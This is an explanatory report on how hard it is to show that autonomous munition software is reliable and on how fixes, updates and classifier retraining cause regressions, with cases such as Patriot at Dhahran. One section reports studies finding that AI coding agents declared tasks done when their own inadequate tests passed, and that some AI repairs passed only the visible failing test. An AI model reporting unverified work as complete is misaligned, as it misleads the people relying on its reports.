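The limit of 3/n holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the weapon's future use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody could calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. This is because a failure probability is an average over situations. If a share w of missions takes place in a situation where the munition fails with probability q, those missions add w × q to the overall failure probability.

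Suppose the munition fails once in 100,000 missions in open country but once in 20 near a busy village market. In the army's operational profile, one mission in 500 is near a market. The overall failure probability is then about 1 in 9,000, well below the target of 1 in 1,000. The munition has a 72% chance of passing the 2,995-mission test, which includes only about six missions near a market.

The enemy then notices that munitions make mistakes near markets, and parks its trucks there. Half of all missions now take place near a market. The failure probability rises to 1 in 40, although the software has not changed and the testers calculated correctly. An enemy who keeps looking for weaknesses pushes the failure probability towards its value in the worst situation the enemy can create. Random trials provide very little evidence about that value, because they include so few examples of that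 situation.

Testers can partly protect themselves by testing each kind of situation separately. If the munition completes 2,995 missions without error near markets, another 2,995 in open country and so on, it meets the error-rate target however the enemy mixes these situations. Testing twenty kinds would take 59,900 missions. But the enemy can still pick the worst scene of each kind or create a kind that wasn't tested.

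### When the trials are too much alike

If the army flies all 2,995 missions over one range in one dry week, it learns much less than it would from 2,995 independent missions. In the extreme case, the missions are so alike that either all of them succeed or all of them fail. If each mission fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n missions is then 1 − p instead of (1 − p)^n, and missions after the first add no evidence.

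Testers seldom know how alike their trials are. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models testers who think it 5% likely that failures and successes come in clusters, because a failure is more likely after another failure than it ordinarily is. The model treats both probabilities as unknown, and the paper calculates the lowest confidence consistent with the testers' beliefs. At first, each successful trial raises that confidence almost as much as it would if the trials were independent. After a peak, however, confidence falls towards zero as the run of successes grows longer.

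A long run of successful tests can lower confidence in a weapon, as an invented example shows. Before testing, a team thinks there is a 60% chance that its munition is good and fails once in 20,000 missions, and a 35% chance that it is bad and fails once in 1,000. The remaining 5% is the chance that the munition is bad but the trials cannot reveal its faults, perhaps because the test missions are too easy. After 3,000 missions without a failure, the team should be 88% confident that the munition is good, because a bad one would probably have failed by then if the trials could reveal its faults. After 100,000 missions without a failure, that confidence should drop to 7%. Even a good munition should have failed about five times by then, so the most likely explanation is that something is wrong with the trials.

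Salako and Zhao's result is a deliberate worst case, and it depends on assuming there is no chance that the software is perfect. Their early results suggest that the fall in confidence is much less of a problem if testers have reason to think the software might be perfect. That may help with a small piece of hand-written code, but not with a classifier, which nobody expects to be perfect.

A follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), allowed for some failures during the test and applied the method to nuclear plants and self-driving cars. In some cases, a clean record justified less confidence than a record with a few failures. Salako and Zhao also found that unless testers start with a certain amount of confidence, even favourable results will eventually count against the system. One precaution is to slip in a release known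 to be faulty and see whether the trials expose it.

Starting beliefs matter even when the trials are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared two ways of stating them. A tester who considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely needs 4,602 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that the next 46 will succeed. A more cautious tester, who states only how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of three broad ranges and assumes the worst within them, needs 46,861. If one trial fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. Both testers see the same results, and their beliefs agree as far as the cautious one has stated them, so the tenfold difference with no failures comes only from the first tester's extra assumptions.

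### Missed failures and new releases

A clean record also depends on the test oracle, meaning the people or programs that mark the results. If the oracle misses half of the failures at random, 2,995 missions with no recorded failures show only that the munition fails less than once in 500. The army could make up for this by flying twice as many missions. But more missions will not correct a mistake that the oracle shares with the munition's classifier. If both take a farmer's old army truck for an enemy vehicle, the record will show a success every time.

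All these figures apply to a single release. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, says the conservative approach after a repair is to treat the program as new and count only the failure-free trials since the repair. Waymo's safety figures pool many releases, because dividing the miles between them would weaken the statistics, so they describe the average performance of a changing series of programs. Waymo uses a separate set of checks to approve each new release.

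### Targets that tests can reach

Modest reliability targets are practical to test. At ten flights a day, an army could in a month fly the 299 missions without a failure needed for a target of 1 failure in 100. The 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000 would take ten months, which is possible for an important weapon whose software stays the same.

Littlewood describes the software that helps protect the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. It was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers tested it intensively, but they couldn't derive a failure probability directly from the results because the tests weren't a representative sample of real demands. Experts also considered how the software had been written and what an automatic analysis of the code had found. They agreed that the evidence supported 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in 10,000. A reassessment of the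 whole plant's safety showed that 1 in 1,000 was enough, and a much simpler hard-wired system also backed up the software. Engineers later ran the kind of statistical test that the stricter figure requires, with about 46,000 demands without a failure for 99% confidence.

Reactor software is much easier to test than weapon software. Engineers understand the physical events that require the software to act and can simulate them, and no enemy alters the reactor to find the event that the software handles worst.

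### What failure rate does a weapon need?

Whether a modest target is good enough depends partly on how many weapons the army will fire. With a target of 1 in 1,000, an army that fires 5,000 munitions should expect about five of them to attack the wrong thing. If it wants at least an even chance that none does, each may fail no more than about once in 7,200 missions, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 21,600 trials without a failure. To meet the same standard for any number of munitions, the army has to test about 4.3 times as many missions as it expects to fly in the war.

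The error rate also depends on what counts as a use. Patriot mistakenly shot down two aircraft in Iraq, which is one per 20,000 coalition sorties but 18% of Patriot's engagements. A state that wanted to make its weapon look good would publish the first figure.

Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. The sophisticated technology that protects users from the enemy is at odds with the simple, conservative designs that protect them from the system's own faults. Accepting this trade-off is reasonable for a fighter pilot, who faces both risks. It is much harder to justify for a loitering munition, because its sophistication does not protect the people in a bus it attacks by mistake.

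States have set numerical limits on the failures of other weapons. The 1996 protocol on mines to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires that anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery be designed so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. A maker can check this by setting out a few thousand mines and waiting, because the enemy has little influence on whether a timer runs down. The US directive on autonomous weapons sets no numerical limit on unintended engagements. The contract for a particular weapon could still include one, but outsiders may never see it. They cannot judge whether 300 missions without an unintended engagement were enough, or whether the army needed 30,000, unless they know the limit and what counts as a use.

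## How can a fix or a new feature change behaviour elsewhere?

Software does not wear out, so a release that handled a situation correctly in March will do so in June, given the same inputs and stored values. Its behaviour changes when people change it, usually to fix a fault or add a function. They tend to focus on one small part of the program, but that part shares memory, processor time and unwritten assumptions with the rest, so the change can break something elsewhere that used to work. This is called a regression, and regression tests are meant to catch it.

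### How a change spreads through ordinary code

Suppose several components of a munition read a single stored value, its altitude above sea level. An engineer working on the fuze needs the height above the ground, so she changes the stored value to that. The fuze now works better. But the tracker still subtracts the elevation of the terrain from the stored value before it places vehicles on the map. On a coastal test range two metres above sea level, the error is only two metres and nobody notices. Over farmland 100 metres above sea level, a munition flying 300 metres above the ground uses a height of 200 metres in its calculations and places every vehicle a third closer than it really is.

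A change can also spread through timing. One part of the munition's software refreshes the list of vehicles in view, and another picks a target from that list. The refresh takes 10 milliseconds and picking starts 20 milliseconds after the refresh begins, so the list is always complete. Then an engineer adds a better haze filter, which works correctly but lengthens the refresh to 25 milliseconds in busy scenes. The software now sometimes picks from a half-finished list that pairs the truck's label with the bus's position.

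*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces concurrency bugs to instructions that run at the same time and finish in an unexpected order. The order can differ from run to run, so the same test may pass once and then fail. Even adding a recorder to catch the fault can shift the timing enough to hide it.

Two functions can each work alone but conflict when both are active. Suppose one software update makes a munition descend and disarm itself when its battery runs low, and a later update makes it climb to regain its satellite navigation signal when the enemy jams it. Each function passes its own tests. But if the battery runs low during jamming, the munition may alternate between climbing and descending until it runs out of power and comes down wherever it is. A munition with 20 functions has 190 pairs that could conflict, and adding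 one more function creates another 20.

A repair can also expose an existing fault. Suppose the munition's software used to drop every vehicle after the fiftieth from its list, and an engineer corrects this. The tracker numbers vehicles with two digits, so in very heavy traffic the hundredth vehicle now overwrites the record of an earlier one. The two-digit limit was in the first release but was harmless while the list stopped at 50. Something similar happened in 2021 to Log4j, a widely used program that records what other software does. *Tracking Code Bug Fix Ripple Effect* describes how repairs to known security holes in it exposed further ones.

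Finally, engineers can correct an error in one place and miss other places that need the same repair. Components that shared the error may have worked well together, but after a partial repair they no longer agree. This probably contributed to the software failure that kept a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud missile at Dhahran in 1991.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery was protecting the air base there, but it did not fire. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditors, examined the battery's software and explained the failure in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

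When the radar first detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time between radar pulses to predict where it would be a moment later. The radar then examined only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object was there, the system confirmed it as a Scud and could fire. If the range gate was in the wrong place, the system discarded the real missile's echo because it fell outside the gate.

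Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, one tenth has endless digits, as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut the number off. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), calculated that the stored value was too small by one part in 2^20, or roughly a millionth. The error in the calculated time therefore grew steadily for as long as the system ran:

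| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

According to GAO, the Patriot system would lose track of a Scud after about 20 hours of continuous operation, because the target would no longer be inside its range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

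Skeel, a computer scientist, noticed that this explanation was incomplete. To follow a missile, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both times are 0.3433 seconds slow, almost all of the error cancels when the computer subtracts one from the other. For two pulses exactly one second apart after 100 hours, the original code would have calculated 360,000.6567 − 359,999.6567, which is one second. The remaining error of about a millionth of a second would not have mattered.

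The Army designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft, and before and during the Gulf War its programmers changed the software several times to cope with much faster ballistic missiles. One change added a more accurate way to convert clock time. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer then subtracted a time converted the old, inaccurate way from one converted the new way (360,001.0000 − 359,999.6567) and got 1.3433 seconds, about a third of a second too long. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that extra time. The program would have tracked missiles correctly if it had used either conversion throughout.

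Skeel does not say who told him about the partial change, and the auditors do not mention it, although they checked the program's code themselves. But both accounts give exactly the same size for the error, and only Skeel's explains why the error did not cancel out.

An ordinary test would have missed the problem, because after an hour the gate was off by only seven metres, which made no practical difference. The Army expected Patriot units to move often and to run for only a few hours at each site, so its testers had little reason to leave one on for four days. Nobody had listed running time as a factor to test. After the war the Army added an endurance test.

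Israeli units found the problem by using external data recorders on their own batteries. US commanders refused the recorders for fear that they might shut the system down. On February 11 the Israelis reported that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The Patriot office had a correction ready by February 16. On February 21 the office warned users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, but didn't say how long that was. Restarting the system every few hours would have reset the clock, and each restart took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

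One update probably created the fatal error, but a later one would have removed it if it had arrived two days earlier, so the case is not an argument for leaving weapon software alone. The later update still might not have saved the soldiers, because there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### How often do repairs go wrong?

Several groups have counted how often software repairs contain mistakes. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) sampled repairs for faults found after release in four large operating systems: Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial product. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the repairs were incorrect and affected users. Among repairs for concurrency bugs, the figure was 39%.

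If an army repairs one fault in its munition each month, and 15% of repairs are bad, the chance of at least one bad repair within a year is 1 − 0.85^12, or 86%. Not every bad repair is a regression, because some only fail to cure the original fault. Weapon makers may also test their repairs more thoroughly than the makers of operating systems did. But Yin and colleagues found that people who had never worked on the affected files made 27% of the bad repairs, and weapons stay in service so long that it is hard to avoid giving repairs to people new to the code. Patriot's code, for example, was about 20 years old when the Gulf War began.

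*Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* (Gu, Barr and colleagues, 2010) found that bad repairs made up as much as 9% of all recorded bugs in three Java projects. This figure is lower than the one in the operating-system study, but the two aren't directly comparable because that study measured bad repairs as a share of repairs. One bad repair can also lead to another. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) found chains in which repairing one regression caused a second, and repairing the second caused a third.

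Whether a repair is worth this risk depends on how much trouble the fault causes. Edward Adams of IBM studied this in 1984, using failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products. His data are the source of the 5,000-year faults that Littlewood and Strigini described. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, used them to compare the number of faults with the number of failures that users would see:

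| Average time between failures caused by one fault | Share of faults repaired | Share of failures users see |
|---|---|---|
| 1,580 years or more | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| 16 to 500 years | 37.0% | 43.3% |
| 5 years or less | 1.4% | 53.7% |

More than 60% of the repairs therefore did almost nothing for the typical user. Zhao (2026) illustrates this in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*: removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years on average prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes one every five years prevents 0.2.

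Such repairs can even cause more failures than they prevent. Repairing a fault that causes one failure every 5,000 years prevents 0.0002 failures a year. Suppose that 15% of repairs are bad, and that only one in a hundred of the bad ones creates a new fault that causes a failure every five years. On average, the repair then adds 0.15 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0003 failures a year. Adams concluded that once software had been in use for some time, typical users were better off installing a repair after they had the problem it fixed than installing every repair in advance.

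An army cannot simply adopt this advice. Adams counted failures without weighing their severity, and a fault that makes the munition attack a bus once in 5,000 years may be worth repairing even if an equally rare frozen screen is not. An enemy who discovers a rare fault can also trigger it often. But the advice is still a reason not to repair every fault just because each repair looks harmless.

Cobb and Mills went further, saying Adams had traced most failures to earlier attempted repairs. Linger also went further in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* (1993), writing that some products reached a point where programmers introduced new errors as fast as they removed old ones. Cobb, Mills and Linger were all promoting Cleanroom, a development method that replaces much trial-and-error debugging with logical proof, so they had a reason to make debugging look bad. The later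 counts suggest that bad repairs are common but cause a minority of faults.

### The F-35's software updates

The American F-35 fighter is a recent military example. Its programme planned to deliver improved software every six months. Around 2020 the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to Congress on weapon trials, wrote that changes meant to add functions or fix deficiencies had often made the aircraft's software less stable or harmed other functions. This is the testers' overall judgement, so it cannot be compared with the percentages for operating systems.

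A larger upgrade, to the F-35, went worse. In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new jets because the software for their more powerful computers was not ready. Congress's auditors reported in 2024 that some test pilots had to restart the radar and electronic warfare systems in mid-flight. Earlier F-35s had flown with those functions for years, but the new jets had both new hardware and new software, and it is not clear from public accounts how much each contributed to the problems. Deliveries resumed after a year, with a reduced version of the software that was good enough for training but not for combat.

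An F-35 pilot can restart a failed radar or fly home without it. An autonomous munition has no pilot, so its makers have to write the restart into the software, and this added function can conflict with the others.

### When AI writes the change

Software companies now give many fixes and new features to coding agents, AI systems that edit a program, run tests and report that the job is done. Evidence is mixed on whether these agents break more than people do. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers (2026)* compared about 60,000 code changes and found potential breaking changes in 3.45% of those by AI agents and 7.40% of those by people. People may have been given the harder jobs, so this doesn't show that the agents were more careful.

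AI agents break existing code more often when the task is harder. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) gave agents 199 tasks in a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Many of the tasks required changes to code that the rest of the compiler also used. Claude Opus 4.7 broke at least one existing test in 16% of the tasks, and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did so in 27%, though stronger models have appeared since.

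The closest match to a weapon with monthly releases is a software project that goes through a long series of changes, each built on the one before. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) created 280 such series of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 real projects. Ten agents worked through them without being told whether earlier work was correct. When given single requests on sound code, the agents completed 95% of them on average, but only 51% of the full series ended with every test passing.

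In 23% to 43% of the attempts, depending on the model, a later request broke a test that had passed, usually one for the agent's own earlier work. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. Spread over 20 requests, this is a risk of roughly 1% to 3% per request, which looks tolerable for one update but adds up over many. The per-request risk is close to the rate for AI agents in the comparison with people.

Cuadron and Gupta blame the coding agents' failures more on mistakes the agents missed than on bad code. The agents considered a request finished when their own tests passed, but those tests often missed the error. The next request then failed about twice as often as it would have on sound code. Agents were little better at judging finished work, giving the right verdict 53% of the time. When they learned from an outside check that a request had failed and could try once more, they completed 59% of the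 series of requests instead of 51%. But the extra repairs also raised the share of series with a broken test by 3 to 9 percentage points.

Passing a test for the original fault is weak evidence that a repair has no side effects, whoever makes it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair (2026)* describes an experiment in which AI systems could see the test that reproduced a fault. Some of their repairs passed that test but failed others that the researchers had withheld. Showing an AI agent what its change could affect helps. In *TDAD (2026)*, an agent that received a map of the links between code and tests broke 1.8% of the existing tests over 100 tasks, down from 6.1%, but it also delivered fewer repairs.

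### Why retraining is harder to contain

In ordinary code, an engineer can often limit a change to specific cases. A new rule that begins "if the vehicle is muddy" doesn't change how the software treats clean vehicles, provided that nothing else depends on the rule. Retraining a classifier on muddy vehicles can also change how it scores clean ones, because the same stored numbers produce the scores for every vehicle.

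Retraining a classifier to fix one error can cause another. Suppose a simple classifier rates each vehicle from 0 to 1 on how much its rear looks like an army cargo bed and on how green it is. Its truck score is 0.6 × bed + 0.4 × green, where 0.6 and 0.4 are weights set by training, and the munition may attack above 0.5. A muddy army truck with a bed rating of 0.75 and a green rating of 0.1 scores 0.49, so the munition doesn't recognise it as a target. The maker adds pictures of muddy trucks and retrains, which changes the formula to 0.8 × bed + 0.2 × green. The muddy truck now scores 0.62. But a white delivery lorry with ratings of 0.7 and 0 goes from 0.42 to 0.56, so the munition may now attack it, even though the change was meant only to help it recognise muddy army trucks. A real classifier has millions of weights, and retraining can change all of them at once.

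The average can improve while this happens. Suppose the army tests the old and new releases on the same 10,000 pictures. The old release gets 95% right and the new one 96%, but 2% of the pictures are ones that only the old release got right:

| | New release right | New release wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old release right** | 9,300 | 200 |
| **Old release wrong** | 300 | 200 |

The new release corrects 300 mistakes and makes 200 new ones, which researchers call negative flips. These are half of its 400 errors, and they are on pictures that the army had reason to think were safe. The negative flip rate is the share of all pictures that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, which here is 200/10,000, or 2%.

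The 200 flips may be spread across all kinds of vehicle or concentrated in one. If the set contains 300 ambulances and the old release recognised 290 of them, the new one could recognise only 90 and still score 96% overall. An officer who sees only the two overall scores would approve the update.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured how common negative flips are in image classifiers, meaning pictures that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They compared two copies of a standard classifier that had the same design and training pictures and differed only in the random numbers from which training began. Both were right 78.3% of the time, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the test pictures, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. So even an update that changes nothing on purpose can cause new errors on about one picture in 20.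 When the researchers replaced an old, weak classifier with a much better one, the negative flip rate was still about 3%.

*ELODI (2022)* reports that flips include mistakes the new model makes with high confidence, so a munition that refused to act on borderline pictures would still make some of these mistakes. Recent language models behave similarly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small, openly available models. In every update they measured on one set of programming problems, the new version failed at least 8% of the problems the old one had solved. Low confidence explained only part of the flips, and no single warning sign worked for all tasks and updates.

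Retraining a classifier can also disrupt the ordinary code around it. Engineers chose the munition's attack threshold to suit the old release's scores. If the new release scores everything slightly higher, it may rank vehicles just as well but still push some buses over the unchanged threshold. Yan and colleagues observed that companies updated trained models only occasionally, even though better ones kept appearing, because updates risked breaking later processing steps.

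Training methods can reduce the number of negative flips, but the only sure way to avoid them all is to keep the old model, including its mistakes. The same researchers penalised a new model for departing from the old one, mainly on pictures that the old one had got right. This cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and hardly changed the overall error rate. Combining many models and averaging their outputs cut the negative flip rate to 1.7%, but the combination was about 16 times as large, which would make it hard to fit into a small munition. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training (2025)* reports a large reduction without the loss of accuracy that such methods can cause.

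Keeping the old model as a check on the new one is more useful. In the example, the munition could attack only if both releases classified a vehicle as a truck. Both would be wrong on at most 200 of the 10,000 pictures, whereas the new release by itself is wrong on 400. The munition would fail to attack some real trucks and need more computing power, and the check would not help with the pictures that both releases get wrong.

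Comparing releases also makes flips easier to find. If testers show both releases the same pictures, they have to check by hand only those on which the two disagree, about 500 instead of 10,000. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to whole driving scenes in a simulator. Its program searches for realistic scenes in which two versions of a self-driving system behave differently, then uses metamorphic tests to check which version reacts less consistently. It found more serious differences than simpler search methods did, but like any search, it cannot show that no others remain.

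All these flip rates are for single pictures or problems, not whole missions. The munition needs a high truck score for several seconds before it attacks, so one bad frame may do no harm. But successive frames show nearly the same view, and a classifier that is wrong about one will often be wrong about the next. Even rare new failures can exceed the army's limit. If that limit is one failure in 1,000 missions, an update that causes new failures in one mission in 500 gives the munition twice the allowed failure rate, even if it fixes every failure of the old release.

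## How much must be tested again after an update, and at what cost?

Suppose a munition running its March software release flies 2,995 random missions without a failure, enough to support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000. In April the maker changes the software. On the strict view, which Littlewood called conservative, none of those missions count towards the new release, and the army must start testing again.

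*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) argues, roughly, that once engineers have fixed bugs in a component with a long service record, they usually have to treat it as a different component. It also argues that even an unchanged component can lose the benefit of its record if its surroundings change. Engineers on the first Ariane 5 rocket reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4 and tested it less because of its good record. The rocket failed in June 1996. Its greater horizontal acceleration crashed both the main guidance computer and its backup, and the autopilot then treated their diagnostic data as real positions and speeds.

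The strict rule is hard to defend for trivial changes. If the April release only corrects a spelling mistake in the maintenance log, the army would learn almost nothing from another 2,995 missions. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) write that assessors often keep either all of the old evidence or none of it. Engineers and statisticians have proposed several ways of keeping part of it.

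### Predicting a repaired program from its past

The oldest approach, the reliability growth model, dates from the early 1970s. Testers run a program until it fails, repair the fault, run the new version until it fails, and so on. If failures become rarer at a steady pace, the testers extend the trend to estimate the reliability of the latest version, which has hardly run.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who had measured a program's failure probability per input as they removed its bugs one by one. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms, ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415k, where p is the failure probability and k the number of bugs removed:

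| Bugs removed | Measured failure probability | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| 6 | 0.00077 | 0.00026 |
| 7 | not measured | 0.000063 |

They then asked how long a tester would need to reach the extreme target for aircraft software, one failure in a billion 10-hour missions. At ten inputs a second, that allows a failure probability of about 3 × 10^-15 per input. According to the line, the tester must first find and remove 23 bugs, and the 23rd is so rare that finding it would take 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. That is less than the 1.1 million years needed for direct testing, but still too long to be useful.

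The munition's target failure rate is much easier to reach, and the program in the table was already below one failure in 1,000 inputs after six repairs. For a target like that, the problem with the growth model is that it is inaccurate. Its line implies that each repair removes about three-quarters of the remaining failures. The first two steps in the table removed more than that, but the last three removed only 19%, 44% and 35%. After the sixth repair, the program failed three times as often as the line predicts. An army that relied on the line's next value would expect a single repair to cut the failure rate to one-twelfth.

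Even a smoother trend would give weaker evidence about the latest release than about earlier ones, and the latest release is the one the army needs to know about. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) discusses growth models fitted to 51 months of Waymo's records of disengagements, when a car's self-driving system hands over control or its safety driver takes over. It recommends such forecasts for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe. The failure rate can fall over many updates even if a few of them made the system worse. If the latest update is one of those, the forecast stays as favourable as before until the next failure, which comes earlier than predicted.

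### When the new release is only thought to be better

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what an old system's record can show about its replacement if the tester merely believes that the replacement is no worse. The tester has to state only how much doubt remains about the old system, such as a 1% chance that it fails more than once in 1,000 uses, and how confident they are that the new system is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues then calculate the highest average failure probability that fits both statements.

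Call the doubt about the old release d, the confidence in the new one c, and the old release's claimed limit p. Before anybody has tested the new release, the worst case is

1 − (c − d)(1 − p)

With a doubt of 1%, a confidence of 90% and a limit of 0.001, the worst-case probability of failure is 0.111, or about one failure in nine missions. The 1% doubt and the 10% left over from the 90% confidence add up to an 11% chance that something is wrong, and the tester has not ruled out that the new release would then fail on every mission. In the other 89% of cases, the new release may still fail as often as the old release's limit of 0.001 allows.

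Trials of the new release quickly improve this figure:

| Clean trials of the new release | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 91 |
| 10 | 1 in 195 | 1 in 585 | 1 in 740 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 960 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Ten clean trials help a lot because they practically rule out a release that always fails. Later trials help less, and no number of them can bring the estimated chance of failure below 1 in 1,000, because the tester never claimed that the old release was better than that. This limit disappears if the tester thinks there is a real chance that the old software had no faults, but image classifiers do have faults.

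The figures in the table are averages, so "1 in 960" after 1,000 trials is a weaker claim than the 95% limit, which takes 2,995 trials. The March release's test record helps most when there are few new trials. A tester who ignored that record and considered every failure probability equally likely would estimate the chance of failure at 1 in 12 after ten clean trials and about 1 in 1,000 after a thousand, by which point the record no longer helps.

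Littlewood and colleagues show that describing everything known about the old release as a range of probabilities, then using the same range as the starting point for the new one, is too optimistic even if the tester is certain that the new release is no worse. This is because an update may have improved a bad release just enough that its remaining faults cause no failures in the trials. In one of their examples, after 100,000 trials without a failure, the careful calculation gives a failure probability about three times as high as reusing the old range does.

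The method depends on how confident one can be that the new release is no worse than the old one, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had quantified that confidence. For a repair, they suggest 50% as a cautious figure, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. In operating systems, 15% to 24% of repairs were found to be faulty, which suggests a confidence of around 80%, or somewhat higher because some of those repairs only failed to fix the original fault rather than making the software worse. A confidence of 99% would need strong evidence of its own.

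When the safety target is strict, a few percentage points of doubt about an update can greatly increase the testing required. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies a related method to a self-driving car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The company wants to be 95% confident that the updated version kills no more often than human drivers do. If it is certain that the update did no harm, it can count all the old miles and needs no new ones. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million new miles without a death. If it is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version had to drive.

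That seemingly absurd last result arises because the assessor starts with different beliefs about the two versions. The 69 million miles were enough for the old version only because the assessor already believed, with 90% confidence, that the car was a hundred times safer than the target. The assessor has only a weaker belief about the new version, that it is probably no worse than the old one. An army that approved its first release largely on trust in the maker's methods could face the same problem with the first update.

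Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues studied a milder change, the same car and software moving from winter to summer traffic in one city. In their example, an assessor who is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter can replace about 120 summer scenarios with 1,000 failure-free winter ones. Further winter driving adds less and less. They leave software updates to future work.

Carmakers can also spread the risk over time. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company limits the early use of its cars and expands it as evidence of safe operation builds up. An army could issue a new release to one unit first, but the early trials would then be real attacks.

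### Working out what a change can affect

Engineers can also examine what an update changed inside the software, which the statistical methods ignore. Change impact analysis begins by tracing the program's dependencies: which parts read a value that the change can alter, which parts use their results, and so on. If an engineer redefines the munition's stored altitude to suit the fuze, the trace identifies the tracker, which reads the same value. Regression test selection then uses the trace to choose which old tests to repeat. Engineers call a selection method safe if it never leaves out a test whose result the change could have altered.

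A safe selection of tests can spare the army from repeating most of a test campaign. Suppose the April release changes only the code that responds when the enemy jams the munition's satellite navigation, and that this code ran in 300 of March's 2,995 missions. The other 2,695 missions would have gone the same way with the April software, so their results still count. If the army flies 300 new missions with jamming and all of them succeed, it can again claim less than one failure in 1,000, with the same confidence as before and about a tenth of the flights.

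Carrying over earlier test results works only if the analysis has found every dependency. Engineers can trace which parts of the software read which values and still miss that a new filter takes 15 milliseconds longer and delays everything after it. If they leave out timing, shared memory or the limits of a table, they will carry over results that no longer hold and skip the tests that would have exposed the error.

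The method does not help when a classifier is retrained. If the selection tool tracks only source code, it finds no change and selects no tests. If it also tracks the file that holds the classifier's weights, it selects all 2,995 missions, because every mission used the classifier.

In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) looked for an alternative to retesting everything after an update. They used simulated robot arms that do a job in four phases (reaching, grasping, lifting and placing), with a separately trained module for each phase. In one task, where two arms put a peg into a hole, one candidate module succeeded in 88% of trials on its own, while the alternatives succeeded in at most 32%. Including the 88% module raised the success rate of the whole job by up to 52 percentage points. Measuring how differently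 the modules behaved is an obvious and quick check, but it failed to identify this module as the important one.

Testing the new module by itself worked better. Qin and colleagues compared several ways of deciding whether an update had made the robot worse, using 48 updates. Testing the module alone gave the right verdict on 36 of them, the same number as re-running the whole job every time. A combination, which re-ran the whole job only when the module's own results were close, was right on 39 and took half as much effort as always re-running it. The combination clearly saved effort, but three more correct verdicts out of 48 are too few to show that it is more accurate.

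Expecting the same saving for the munition would be risky. A few dozen trials are enough to detect a 52-percentage-point change in a robot's success rate in either direction, but the munition's testers are looking for changes of a tenth of a percentage point. Qin and colleagues also point out that nobody can prove from the code that a selection method is safe for a retrained module. Testers can only measure how often the method has missed something.

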